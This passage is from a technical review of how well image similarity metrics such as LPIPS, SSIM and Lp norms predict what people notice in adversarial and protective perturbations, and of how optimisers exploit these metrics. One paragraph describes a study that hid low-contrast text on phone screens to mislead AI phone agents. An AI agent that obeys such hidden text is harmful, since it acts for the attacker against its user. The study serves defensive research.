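The LPIPS cap does much better than a fixed strength because it allows larger pixel changes where texture hides them, and many hard artworks are highly textured. But it allows about the same visible change in every picture, so easy artworks are changed more than necessary and hard ones reach the cap before they have enough protection. The cap also uses a single tool, which works badly on some pictures, and even in the easiest quarter, 5.6% of artworks didn't get enough protection. With the best tool for each picture, more than three quarters of the artworks could have been sufficiently protected at 4/255 or less.

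PATINA's advantage comes with larger perceptual changes to difficult pictures. Its highest LPIPS on any artwork was 0.394, while the cap kept every picture at or below 0.200. When Kang and colleagues applied a limit of 0.20 to each artwork under both strategies, PATINA left 4.2% of artworks below the threshold and the cap left 7.9%. By ArtSim, a second measure of style, the figures were nearly equal, at 2.9% and 3.2%.

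The settings PATINA chooses also depend on which kind of failure the artist wants to cause. When it chose settings to reduce the quality of the imitations, 95.7% of artworks passed on quality but only 56.3% passed on CSD. An imitation can look bad and still show the artist's style. A stricter threshold, at which 80% of imitations are unusable, was much harder to meet. At an average LPIPS of 0.20, 22.8% of artworks did not meet it with PATINA and 31.9% did not meet it with the cap.

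Most imitators have more than one picture, so Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 20 portfolios of four or five artworks each. At an average LPIPS of 0.15, 14.8% of the portfolios were below the CSD threshold with PATINA, 19.3% with the cap, and 25.4% with the same tool and strength for all. Twenty portfolios are too few for a precise comparison. It is also unclear whether the findings hold for newer generators such as Flux and Qwen-Image, whose architecture differs from that of the models all six tools target.

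## How well the metrics predict what people notice

A similarity limit helps someone who posts a photo only if its metric matches human judgments. Studies that showed people perturbed images report correlations between metric scores and viewers' judgments ranging from 0.94 to slightly below zero.

### Small Lp distances and similar appearance

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether two images that look alike always have a small Lp distance between them (whether a small distance is necessary for similarity), and whether two images with a small Lp distance always look alike (whether it is sufficient).

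Two images can look alike without having a small pixel distance between them. In two examples from earlier research, a tiny photo still shows the same dog or horse after a slight rotation and shift, even though at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values have changed and its L2 distance from the original is at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4.

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people online to choose the right label for very small images. Some people saw the originals, some saw images altered to fool a classifier, and others saw images altered to fool both the classifier and people. The table shows how often they chose correctly. The L0 norm counts how many pixels change.

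| Norm and size of change | Images | Originals | Altered to fool a classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, nearly 5% of pixels | Digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 photos | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photos | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand, and people were confident in their wrong answers (4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5). So a small Lp distance isn't sufficient to ensure that two images look alike either, at least at these limits. But the limits for photos were loose. An L-infinity bound of 0.1 allows a change of about 25 levels out of 255, and an L2 distance of 6 on such a small photo means a typical change of 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits.

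The two sets of altered photos differed mainly in SSIM, which the researchers raised in one set and lowered in the other. SSIM therefore contains information about appearance that the L2 norm lacks, but it can be badly wrong. A portrait of one actor with another's face swapped in scored 0.95 against the original, while the original with added noise scored only 0.87. The slightly turned and shifted horse image scored 0.36.

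*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a person's judgements instead of a metric to guide an evolutionary search for a perturbation. Its examples show that the images people prefer may not be those with the smallest L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes.

### A test of constant thresholds

People can notice a change to an image long before it makes them misidentify what the image shows, so labels are a crude measure of visibility. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the point at which people notice a change. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used Lp norms in attacks. Half of these did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

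If people notice a change once its distance from the original passes a fixed threshold, all just noticeably different versions of one photo should have the same distance from it, whatever kind of change they contain. This prediction can be tested without knowing the threshold. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The participant saw a photo of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels wide and high.
2. Pressing the right arrow key made one kind of change stronger, and pressing the left arrow key made it weaker.
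3. The participant submitted the image when the change became just noticeable. For some changes, they could give up if they still saw nothing after 128 steps.
4. This was repeated for ten kinds of change to each photo, with four attention checks in which heavy noise suddenly appeared.

Two of the ten changes came from attacks on a classifier, the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The other eight raised dark pixel values and lowered bright ones by one level per step. Each altered a single value, 288 values, a central square of 101 by 101 pixels, or the whole picture. The analysis uses only the answers of the 42 participants, out of 68, who passed every attention check.

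Each row of the table compares two changes to the same photo and gives the median distance at which people noticed each one. If the metric were correct, the two distances would be about equal.

| Metric | Photo | First change | Distance | Second change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 | Fast gradient sign method | 1,068,581 |
| L2 | Macaw | PGD | 1,049 | Whole picture | 4,402 |
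| L-infinity | Cat | Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |
| Features in a classifier's last hidden layer | Macaw | 288 scattered red values | 1.8 | PGD | 13.6 |

Sen and colleagues also ruled out every other Lp norm. If s values each change by a levels, the Lp norm is a × s^(1/p). So if any Lp norm predicted what people notice, two changes to the same number of values would become noticeable at the same a. In the cat image, however, people noticed changes to 288 red values at a median of 37 levels when the values were around the eyes and 62 when they were scattered. In the panda image, they noticed changes to all three colours of 96 pixels, also 288 values, at 31 levels, and changes to the red values of 288 pixels at 57.5.

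A change to a larger area can be harder to see than a change to a smaller one. In the panda picture, people noticed a change to the central square at a median of 6 levels and a change to the whole picture at a median of 9.5, probably because the square has visible edges.

The quantity 1 − SSIM also had no constant threshold at which people noticed a change. On the panda image, the values at which people noticed the whole-picture change and the fast gradient sign perturbation differed significantly. Earth mover's distance, which measures how much change is needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's, failed a similar test.

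The result for deep features is weaker evidence about LPIPS than it seems. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, while LPIPS combines several layers and normalises their activations. Inception V3 was also the classifier under attack, so the PGD perturbation was designed to change its output and probably moved its features unusually far.

The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, came closest to a constant threshold. It gives large changes more weight than L2 does, but still includes the smaller ones that L-infinity leaves out. In the four-pixel example from the first section, the checkered texture and the single bright dot have the same L2 distance, but their 3-norm distances are 12.7 and 16. The 3-norm distance at which people noticed a change still varied considerably, and the test used only three photos, so the ranking of metrics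 could change with other pictures.

Participants could detect faint perturbations. At the median, they noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation on the panda at an average change of about four levels per pixel value, and the PGD perturbation on the macaw at a typical change of about two. The conditions made detection easier, since participants could switch between stronger and weaker versions as often as they liked, which few people do with a photo online.

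### LPIPS and averages for each attack

Laidlaw and colleagues found much closer agreement between LPIPS and human viewers. Their participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and said whether they were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, including some that warp the image, change its colours or alter its JPEG encoding.

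For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS with the share of "different" answers. Of the networks they tried for computing LPIPS, AlexNet gave the highest correlation, 0.94. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than the L2 norm.

This correlation compares averages for up to 21 combinations of attack and strength, so it says little about single images. An invented example shows how large the difference can be:

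| Attack | LPIPS of three images | Viewers who notice each | Average LPIPS | Average share who notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.2 | 10% |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 40%, 30%, 20% | 0.4 | 30% |
| C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.6 | 50% |

The averages have a correlation of 1, but within each attack, the image with the highest LPIPS is the one whose alteration the fewest people notice. Real data are unlikely to be this extreme, but someone who wants to know whether a particular portrait looks altered still can't rely on the 0.94 correlation.

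Even when a metric correlates highly with what people notice, attacks held to the same limit can differ in how often people notice their changes. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, participants noticed 9% of the changes made by Perceptual PGD and 27% of those made by LPA.

### Metrics against ratings of single images

In the SCOOTER study, people rated single images from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). Fazlija and colleagues compared each perturbed image's average rating with its score on 15 metrics, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR. The table shows the metrics whose scores matched people's ratings best and worst for each attack. A rank correlation of 1 means the metric ranks the images in the same order as people do, and 0 means no relationship.

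| Attack | Type | Best metric | Rank correlation | Worst metric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | TOPIQ | 0.459 | SSIM | 0.071 |
| NCF | Colour | PSNR | 0.149 | WaDIQaM | 0.029 |
| cAdv | Colour | PieAPP | 0.169 | VIF | −0.087 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | TOPIQ | 0.267 | CW-SSIM | 0.005 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | TOPIQ | 0.097 | CW-SSIM | −0.156 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | TOPIQ | 0.135 | CW-SSIM | 0.039 |

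TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, did best on four of the six attacks, but its correlation on cAdv was −0.057. SSIM's poor result on SemAdv is unsurprising, because the attack shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture and greyscale SSIM can miss much of that change.

Some of these correlations probably understate how well the metrics predict what people notice, because the ratings are noisy. Each participant rated 50 perturbed images, which gave only about two ratings per image for NCF, DiffAttack and ACA. Even a perfect metric could not closely match an average of two ratings. Noise is a less likely explanation for AdvPP, whose best correlation was only 0.097 even though it had about ten ratings per image, slightly more than SemAdv.

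The ratings for NCF and cAdv also had little variation for the metrics to predict. They averaged about −1.7, close to the bottom of the scale, so people considered nearly all of the images modified.

Metrics that compare whole sets of images did no better. NCF scored by far the best of the six attacks on a Fréchet distance similar to the FID but computed with a newer network, although people found its images the least convincing. This may be partly because NCF had the most successful images, and smaller sets tend to produce larger distances.

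Fazlija and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It classified most of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack as modified, but only 29% of those from AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP's images was 0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

### Why the results differ

The three studies measured different things. Sen and colleagues tested whether one threshold fits every kind of change, a very demanding standard. A metric can fail that test and still rank attacks well on average, as LPIPS did for Laidlaw and colleagues. Ranking individual images within one attack, as in SCOOTER, is harder because much of the variation comes from the images themselves.

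How well a metric predicts what people notice also depends on whether they are asked to compare a photo with the original or to judge whether it looks real on its own. If an attack repaints a white wall pale blue, anyone comparing the two versions will see the change, and LPIPS or CIEDE2000 may give a large distance, but someone who sees only the blue wall has no reason to suspect anything. A small purple spot on a cheek, by contrast, may barely affect an average score but look wrong even without the original.

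Finally, the two studies used different attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues included many faint perturbations, while SCOOTER used attacks with no Lp limit against a classifier that already resisted small changes. Weak correlations on recoloured or regenerated photos do not show that LPIPS fails equally badly on the fine noise that many protective tools add.

For those tools, LPIPS is a reasonable way to compare the average visibility of perturbations across many photos, especially between strength settings of the same tool. A low LPIPS score is much weaker evidence that any one photo will look untouched.

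### Detection rates at the same pixel bound

Several studies measured how often people detect perturbations under an L-infinity bound. The table shows how widely the results vary.

| Study | What people saw | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Two versions, one second each | 11% | – | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Two face photos side by side | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
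| Redgrave and Czajka | Single bird photos, after seeing examples | More than half | Over 80% | – |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Single images, half of them perturbed | – | 27.4% | 42% |

The bird photos come from Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They first showed 330 people examples of clean and perturbed photos, then asked them to classify 50 more. These were ten photos, each shown as the original and as copies perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People rarely detected the faintest changes. Because each bird appeared five times, participants could compare a noisy version with a cleaner one they remembered, which probably made the task easier than judging an unfamiliar photo.

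*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants saw 25 images perturbed by M-Attack-V2 and 25 clean ones in random order and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They flagged 42% of the perturbed images at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

To interpret such figures, we also need to know how often people flag clean images. If they flag 27% of clean images, a rate of 27.4% for perturbed images means that they can't tell the difference, but if they flag only 5%, they detect a substantial share of the perturbations. Participants made more mistakes on clean images at 8/255 than at 16/255, which suggests that some of the 27.4% were guesses.

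A second test in the same paper compared M-Attack-V2 with three other attacks at 16/255. Ten people saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed. They picked 84% of the images by AnyAttack, 54% of those by SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those by M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Because each person had to pick half the images, the four rates had to average 50%, however visible the changes were. The rates therefore show which attacks are more visible, but not how often people would detect any of them.

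Xu and colleagues also report Z-scores for their face photos as complementary evidence of how well people could tell the versions apart. The scores were −0.39 at 4/255, 0.28 at 8/255 and 1.23 at 16/255. Converting the detection rates in the table with the normal distribution gives almost exactly the same values, so the scores seem to add no independent evidence. Correcting for guessing would also require people's answers to pairs of identical photos.

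Some studies measure how disturbing people find the changes instead of whether they can detect them. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tested protective perturbations meant to stop software from putting someone's face into another picture. Participants saw each image for two seconds on the same 27-inch monitor, then rated its artifacts from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 meant conspicuous damage. The paper reports that its own method, AIR, was less noticeable than two others, DA and CMUA. Participants who gave low ratings may still have noticed a slight change in lighting and not minded it.

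### Viewing conditions and viewers

People usually detect more when they can compare a perturbed image with the original. Sen and colleagues made this especially easy by letting participants switch between versions. Most people who see a protected photo online don't have the original, but the owner does, and may reject a tool because of changes that nobody else would notice.

People also notice more when they know what to look for. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) tested low-contrast text placed on phone screens to mislead AI agents that operate the phone. None of the 186 people shown screenshots noticed it unprompted. After the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it, and about 21.5% could see it only after zooming in or raising the brightness. Even at six times magnification, 35.5% reported seeing nothing.

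Nine more people used the app on their own phones. None noticed the text during use, and only two could faintly make it out once they knew where it was. The text covers a small, low-contrast area, so these figures don't apply to grain across a whole face. They do show how much detection rates can depend on the instructions.

Zooming in should make fine grain easier to notice, more so than coarser artifacts, but standard SSIM and LPIPS give the same score however large the image appears on the screen. Online studies rarely control display size. Fazlija and colleagues excluded phones and tablets but could not standardise screen resolution.

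They also tested participants for colour blindness, since many of their attacks change colours. In each of the six experiments, between 10 and 21 people failed the test, although all had said beforehand that they weren't colour-blind. Some were probably inattentive, as they failed to choose the option for seeing no digit. In the three experiments on colour attacks, stricter filters for inattention changed the average rating of modified images by only about 0.015 points.

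People with a background in machine learning can still miss adversarial perturbations. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack that confines the perturbation to a patch and places it where people are less likely to notice it. All 28 participants in its study had this background, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. When they compared clean and perturbed images side by side, they identified the perturbed one in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an older patch attack. Detection therefore depended heavily on the attack, but the study can't show how much expertise helps because it had no group without this background.

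How people rate an image can also depend on the other images in the test. SCOOTER participants rated unaltered photos at 1.03 on average when the modified images came from NCF, whose colours are often garish, but 0.59 when they came from the subtler AdvPP. People seem to become more suspicious of real photos when the modified ones are harder to recognise.

Results also vary with picture content and quality. Grain that disappears in a dark, blurry snapshot may be obvious on the smooth skin of a studio portrait. *AuraMask* (2026), which develops photo filters against face recognition, asked 315 people to compare original and protected photos side by side. The photos came from a collection that included blurry, dark and partly hidden faces, so the researchers repeated the study with another 315 people and five clear, well-lit portraits.

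### Thresholds that papers quote as safe

Papers disagree about safe limits. The Fawkes tool uses a DSSIM limit of 0.007 (an SSIM of 0.986), but the paper that introduced it also cites a DSSIM of up to 0.2 (an SSIM of 0.60) as imperceptible. Another limit in the literature is a 4% loss of SSIM, which equals a DSSIM of 0.02 (an SSIM of 0.96). The loosest limit allows nearly 29 times as much dissimilarity as the strictest.

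A DSSIM limit of 0.2 is clearly too high for ordinary PGD noise. In the RAID tests described earlier, perturbations at 16/255 had an average DSSIM of 0.185, just under that limit, yet Xu and colleagues' volunteers detected most perturbations with the same pixel bound. The comparison is rough because the images and methods were different, but those differences can't fully explain the gap between what the limit allows and what people noticed.

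Even the strictest limit can allow visible changes. When SSIM's designers brightened the portrait of Einstein evenly by about 12 levels, its SSIM was 0.988, which would pass all three limits. People comparing it with the original might well notice the change, since Sen and colleagues' participants noticed a different whole-picture change at a median of 9.5 levels. Conversely, the slightly rotated and shifted horse image would fail all three limits, although it still looks much like the original.

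LPIPS thresholds also don't reliably show what people will notice. One later paper treats 0.5 as the boundary of visibility, although people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as Perceptual PGD's at that limit. Glaze's much lower budget of 0.05 is based on artists' willingness to post the protected work rather than on whether the changes were visible.

Laidlaw and colleagues set small, medium and large bounds separately for each attack, rather than using a universal threshold, so that people noticed different attacks about equally often at each size. Developers of a protective tool could calibrate its settings the same way, using the kinds of pictures its users post. This need not be expensive, since Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study in which 50 participants give a total of 2,500 ratings of perturbed images costs about £215.

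## How optimisation exploits the gaps in a metric

Researchers usually test a similarity metric on ready-made distortions, such as blur, noise and compression, and check whether its scores match people's ratings. A metric can do well on that test and still be a poor limit on perturbations, because an optimiser isn't confined to those distortions. It searches for the change that affects the model most among all those the metric allows, and it can alter the image most where the metric underestimates how visible the changes are.

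Suppose a metric measures 99 kinds of change correctly but gives the hundredth only a ten-thousandth of the squared distance it should. If that kind never occurs in the test images, the metric's correlation with human ratings is unaffected. But for small changes, squared distance grows with the square of the change's size, so an optimiser can make this kind of change 100 times larger than the distance limit should allow.

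Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, warn that metrics may overfit to widely used rating datasets. Instead of relying on those datasets, they trained image-processing networks to optimise eleven metrics and asked people to judge the resulting pictures.

### Brightness changes under an SSIM limit

An even change in brightness leaves a window's pattern intact, so only SSIM's luminance term falls. If the mean rises from μ by d levels:

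DSSIM = ½ × d² / (μ² + (μ + d)² + C1)

The last column of the table shows how far the whole area could brighten at a DSSIM of 0.007, the limit that Fawkes uses.

| Original mean | DSSIM after a rise of 10 levels | Largest rise at a DSSIM of 0.007 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.038 | 3.7 levels |
| 128 | 0.0014 | 23 levels |
| 200 | 0.0006 | 37 levels |

The metric penalises the same ten-level rise in brightness 27 times as much in the dark area as in the mid-grey one. An optimiser can therefore brighten a pale wall enough that anyone comparing the two versions would probably notice, but it can hardly change a dark coat.

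In all three rows, the largest rise is about 18% of the original brightness because SSIM's luminance term follows Weber's law. Ordinary image files already use a scale on which equal steps look roughly equal, so SSIM in effect corrects for brightness twice. *Understanding SSIM* also objects that Weber's law describes how visible a patch is against its surroundings within one image, not the difference between two images.

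SSIM's strict penalty for changes near black also levels off. Raising a black window to a brightness of 26 brings its DSSIM to 0.495, and raising it to white brings it only to 0.500. An optimiser that has already raised a window to 26 can therefore take it to white with almost no further increase in DSSIM. With a mean DSSIM limit of 0.007, it could turn a square about 50 pixels wide from black to white in a 512 by 512 picture if it changed nothing else.

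### Attacks on LPIPS in both directions

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, tested whether LPIPS can be made too low or too high. To make it too low, they moved each of 30 photos as close as possible to an unrelated picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. To make it too high, they maximised LPIPS while allowing only a small L2 change.

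| Metric | L2 distance from the original at a small metric distance (noisy copy = 1) | Metric distance after a small L2 change (average for two different photos = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.2 | 3.12 |
| LPIPS with SqueezeNet | 15.2 | 1.74 |
| E-LPIPS | 3.0 | 0.63 |

Some images looked very different from the original even though their LPIPS distance from it was as small as the noisy copy's. Others looked almost the same as the original, but their LPIPS distance with VGG was three times that of a different photo. Underestimating the visible difference is the greater danger for a visibility limit, because it allows obvious damage. Overestimating it makes the limit stricter than necessary and weakens the perturbation.

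Kettunen and colleagues traced both failures to how unevenly LPIPS responds to tiny changes. On small test images, its distance grew about 112 million times as fast in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one. Since LPIPS is a squared distance, a change in the least sensitive direction could in principle be more than 10,000 times as large as one in the most sensitive direction and get the same score. In practice, pixels would reach black or white long before the change became that large.

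E-LPIPS applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and reduction in size to both images, then averages the LPIPS distance over many versions. A pattern that barely changes the activations in one version usually changes them more in another. E-LPIPS also compares more layers, including the pixel colours, and randomly switches off 1% of the activations.

Each addition reduced how far the attack could move the image. The distance fell from 16.3 to 14.5 with the extra layers and a smoother way of combining activations, to 10.8 with shifts and flips, to 6.3 with colour changes, to 4.6 with several image sizes, and to 3.0 with the random switching. E-LPIPS still predicted people's choices about as well as ordinary LPIPS. It was correct 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the VGG version of LPIPS and 70.1% for the SqueezeNet version.

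### Lighting changes under an LPIPS penalty

An optimiser set up only to fool a classifier finds the same kind of gap as the E-LPIPS experiments, which were designed to break the metric. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the L2 norm in the C&W attack with an LPIPS-type distance computed with VGG. As in LowKey, this distance is a penalty with no fixed cap. The resulting perturbations were much larger in pixel terms than those from ordinary C&W, but they were smoother and resembled changes in lighting and contrast. Wang and colleagues suggest that VGG has learned to treat such changes as minor because real objects constantly appear under different light. The distance probably also stays small because LPIPS ignores the overall strength of the activations.

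The perturbations also contained recognisable content. When given only the perturbation, one classifier chose the photo's original label or the false one 81% of the time, compared with 40% for ordinary C&W perturbations.

Wang and colleagues call these changes imperceptible based on example pictures, but someone comparing the altered copy with the original could see that the exposure has changed.

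They also ran C&W with SSIM as the distance. The attack fooled the classifier every time but left noise along all four sides of the picture, probably because of how SSIM treats borders. If a program uses only complete windows, a pixel in the middle of the picture belongs to 121 of them, one on the edge to at most 11, and one in the corner to only one. If the program instead pads the picture with black, the artificial edge hides the noise beside it.

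### Small changes that reverse a comparison

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested more metrics on the image comparisons that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. They kept 12,227 cases in which all five people had agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to the original. They then perturbed the image people had chosen until the metric rated the other one closer.

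Their PGD attack could change each value by about four levels out of 255, and another attack changed a single pixel. They also computed perturbations on LPIPS with AlexNet, combining a slight warp with 20 steps of PGD, and tried them on the other metrics. The table shows how many of each metric's originally correct comparisons the attacks reversed.

| Metric | PGD | One pixel | Perturbation computed on LPIPS with AlexNet |
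|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% | 12% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% | 26% |
| WaDIQaM | nearly 100% | 31% | 11% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% | – |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% | 43% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% | 33% |

Before the PGD attack, LPIPS matched people's choices more often than L2 or SSIM did, but the attack reversed a larger share of LPIPS's correct answers than of theirs. A metric's accuracy on ordinary distortions is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves under optimisation.

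These attacks all increase the measured distance of an image that still looks close to the original, so they show where a metric overstates visible differences. They don't show how much visible damage an optimiser could hide under each metric. DISTS, for instance, was hard to attack with PGD, but it may still allow visible damage when used as a limit.

### Metrics trained to resist attack

To make LPIPS more robust, Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a version called R-LPIPS, perturbing one of the two distorted images at each training step and keeping people's original choice as the correct answer. On distortions produced by neural networks, attacking one of the images at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of ordinary LPIPS from 83.5% to 70.0%, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 75.2%. On traditional distortions such as blur, R-LPIPS was about two points more accurate than LPIPS under attack but nearly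 four points less accurate without one.

In another test, Ghazanfari and colleagues maximised the change in the network's activations while limiting pixel changes to 0.05, or about 13/255. Nearly all the images then had an LPIPS above 0.5, while R-LPIPS stayed low. They count this as a success for R-LPIPS because they consider the changes nearly imperceptible. This is doubtful because people in two of the earlier studies detected most perturbations at only 8/255. A metric that gives such changes a low score may be hard to manipulate but still allow visible changes when used as a limit.

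The same problem affects their attacks on perceptually trained classifiers. With a limit of 0.5, replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in Perceptual PGD reduced one classifier's accuracy from 26.6% to 4.3%. They conclude that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks, but R-LPIPS gives lower scores, so the same limit may allow larger changes.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, retested R-LPIPS with a stronger attack. It ran for 100 steps at 4/255 and perturbed the reference image, which affects both comparisons at once. Their own metric compares two images by their features in a version of CLIP trained to resist perturbations. The table gives the percentage of each metric's choices that matched people's. The patch comparisons come from Zhang and colleagues, and NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that differ in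 features such as pose, colour and number of objects.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | Patches | Patches, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (three combined networks) | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim (built to limit the effect of small changes) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

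Random guessing would score 50%, so even the robust CLIP metric did badly under attack on the patches. Their noise, blur and compression are closer to the traces that protective tools leave. The metric's good results on NIGHTS may not help much with visibility either, because Croce and colleagues trained this version of CLIP to give an image nearly the same features with and without a perturbation of up to 4/255. That training makes the metric harder to manipulate but probably also less sensitive to faint grain, which it would need to detect to limit visibility.

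In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) keep visible quality as the goal. They perturb half the images in each training batch and penalise the network when a perturbed image's score falls outside the range of scores for the clean images with the nearest human ratings. Under an 8/255 attack with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the rank correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.94 to 0.60 for their metric and from 0.89 to 0.24 for ordinary LPIPS. LPIPS with R-LPIPS-style training did little better than ordinary LPIPS, falling from 0.86 to 0.27. Their metric is a clear improvement, but it still loses much of its accuracy when an optimiser targets it.

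### When SSIM and LPIPS disagree

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, August 2026) shows that two metrics can give very different results on the same images. The detectors it studies pass an image through the part of a generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures, then measure the LPIPS distance between the image and the rebuilt copy. A small distance suggests that a generator made the image. Two attacks used perturbations to increase this distance. One changed the generator's internal encoding of the image, and the other directly maximised the LPIPS distance.

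At 3/255, both attacks made the detectors unreliable. The perturbed images had an SSIM of about 0.96 with either attack, which would just meet one of the limits that earlier papers describe as imperceptible. But their LPIPS distance from the originals was about 0.24 for the attack on the encoding and 0.38 for the attack that maximised LPIPS. Both exceed 0.2, the setting at which the Glaze team described the changes as clearly visible.

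Demchenko and colleagues consider the attack on the encoding reasonably imperceptible and the other more apparent. LPIPS may exaggerate the difference, because an attack that uses LPIPS in its objective is likely to create patterns to which the metric is unusually sensitive. JPEG compression had lower LPIPS values in the same study despite significant artifacts. Three levels is a small change, and SSIM may be more accurate here, but only a test with observers could settle how visible each attack is.

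A high SSIM can also occur with a very low LPIPS. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) reports a median SSIM of 0.978 and a median LPIPS of 0.006 for its successful attacks, and says that claims about human perception would need a separate evaluation. The two studies used different images and attacks, but an SSIM in the high 0.90s implies little about LPIPS.

### Combining metrics and checking the results

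Limiting several metrics at once blocks any change that at least one of them measures properly. This works best if the metrics have different gaps, which researchers can check with a maximum differentiation competition. They hold one metric's score fixed and push another's as high and as low as possible. If one of the resulting images looks much worse than the other, the fixed metric fails to capture that difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) ran this test on LPIPS and LASI, a metric based on predicting pixels from their neighbours. Each metric exposed failures in the other, and the artifacts looked different. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) uses a similar test with pixel error held fixed, on metrics including SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS.

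Combined limits still miss changes that all the metrics undercount. SSIM and LPIPS may both undercount gradual brightening of a pale area, so adding a limit on pixel or colour changes would help more than adding a second neural network. Combining limits also makes overcounting worse, since one exaggerated score is enough to reject an image. An optimiser can still attack the combination. BiRQA uses SSIM, colour differences and two measures of local detail, but without its special training, its correlation under AutoAttack fell from 0.95 to 0.35.

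Using a separate metric for evaluation takes little effort and is often informative. Ghildyal and Liu reversed nearly all of WaDIQaM's correct comparisons when they attacked it directly, but only 11% with perturbations computed on LPIPS. However, the evaluation metric needs to be substantially different from the one used to compute the perturbations. The same perturbations reversed 43% of the comparisons made by LPIPS with VGG, so it is a weak check on LPIPS with AlexNet.

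A metric is also no longer fully independent of an attack once researchers use it to choose the attack's settings. Dai and colleagues chose the penalty weight for each attack using its similarity scores on the same 1,000 images they used for evaluation. The effect is probably small, because choosing one number per attack gives far less room to exploit the metric than adjusting every pixel, but they could have avoided it by choosing the weights on a second set of images.

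Randomised metrics such as E-LPIPS are harder to exploit. Kettunen and colleagues found this even when their optimiser drew new random transformations at every step. However, a precise score takes at least 300 evaluations, and the protection is uneven. In Ghildyal and Liu's tests, slight warps computed using LPIPS with AlexNet reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct comparisons, but only 6% of those made by ordinary LPIPS with VGG.

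Having people check the images is the most direct remedy, since an optimiser can't compute the gradient of a viewer's opinion. Fazlija and colleagues recommend online sessions of about 18 minutes, paid at £9 an hour, with instructions that don't reveal the study's purpose. Their standard for imperceptibility compares average ratings, so a tool could pass even if it badly damaged a few images. Developers could look for such failures by showing people the images on which SSIM, LPIPS and a colour metric disagree most, along with a random sample.

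## What protection remains after compression and purification

Most of the protection figures so far were measured on images that reached the model exactly as their owners had perturbed them. Online, a website may compress an image on upload, and someone who wants to copy a face or a style can first try to remove the perturbation, which is called purification. Light processing includes compression, resizing and blur, while generative purification uses an image generator to redraw the picture.

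### Why fine changes disappear

JPEG uses the same 8-by-8-pixel blocks and wave patterns as the frequency version of the just-noticeable-difference map, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, because people are less likely to notice the loss of fine detail. Rounding often removes changes smaller than half a step.

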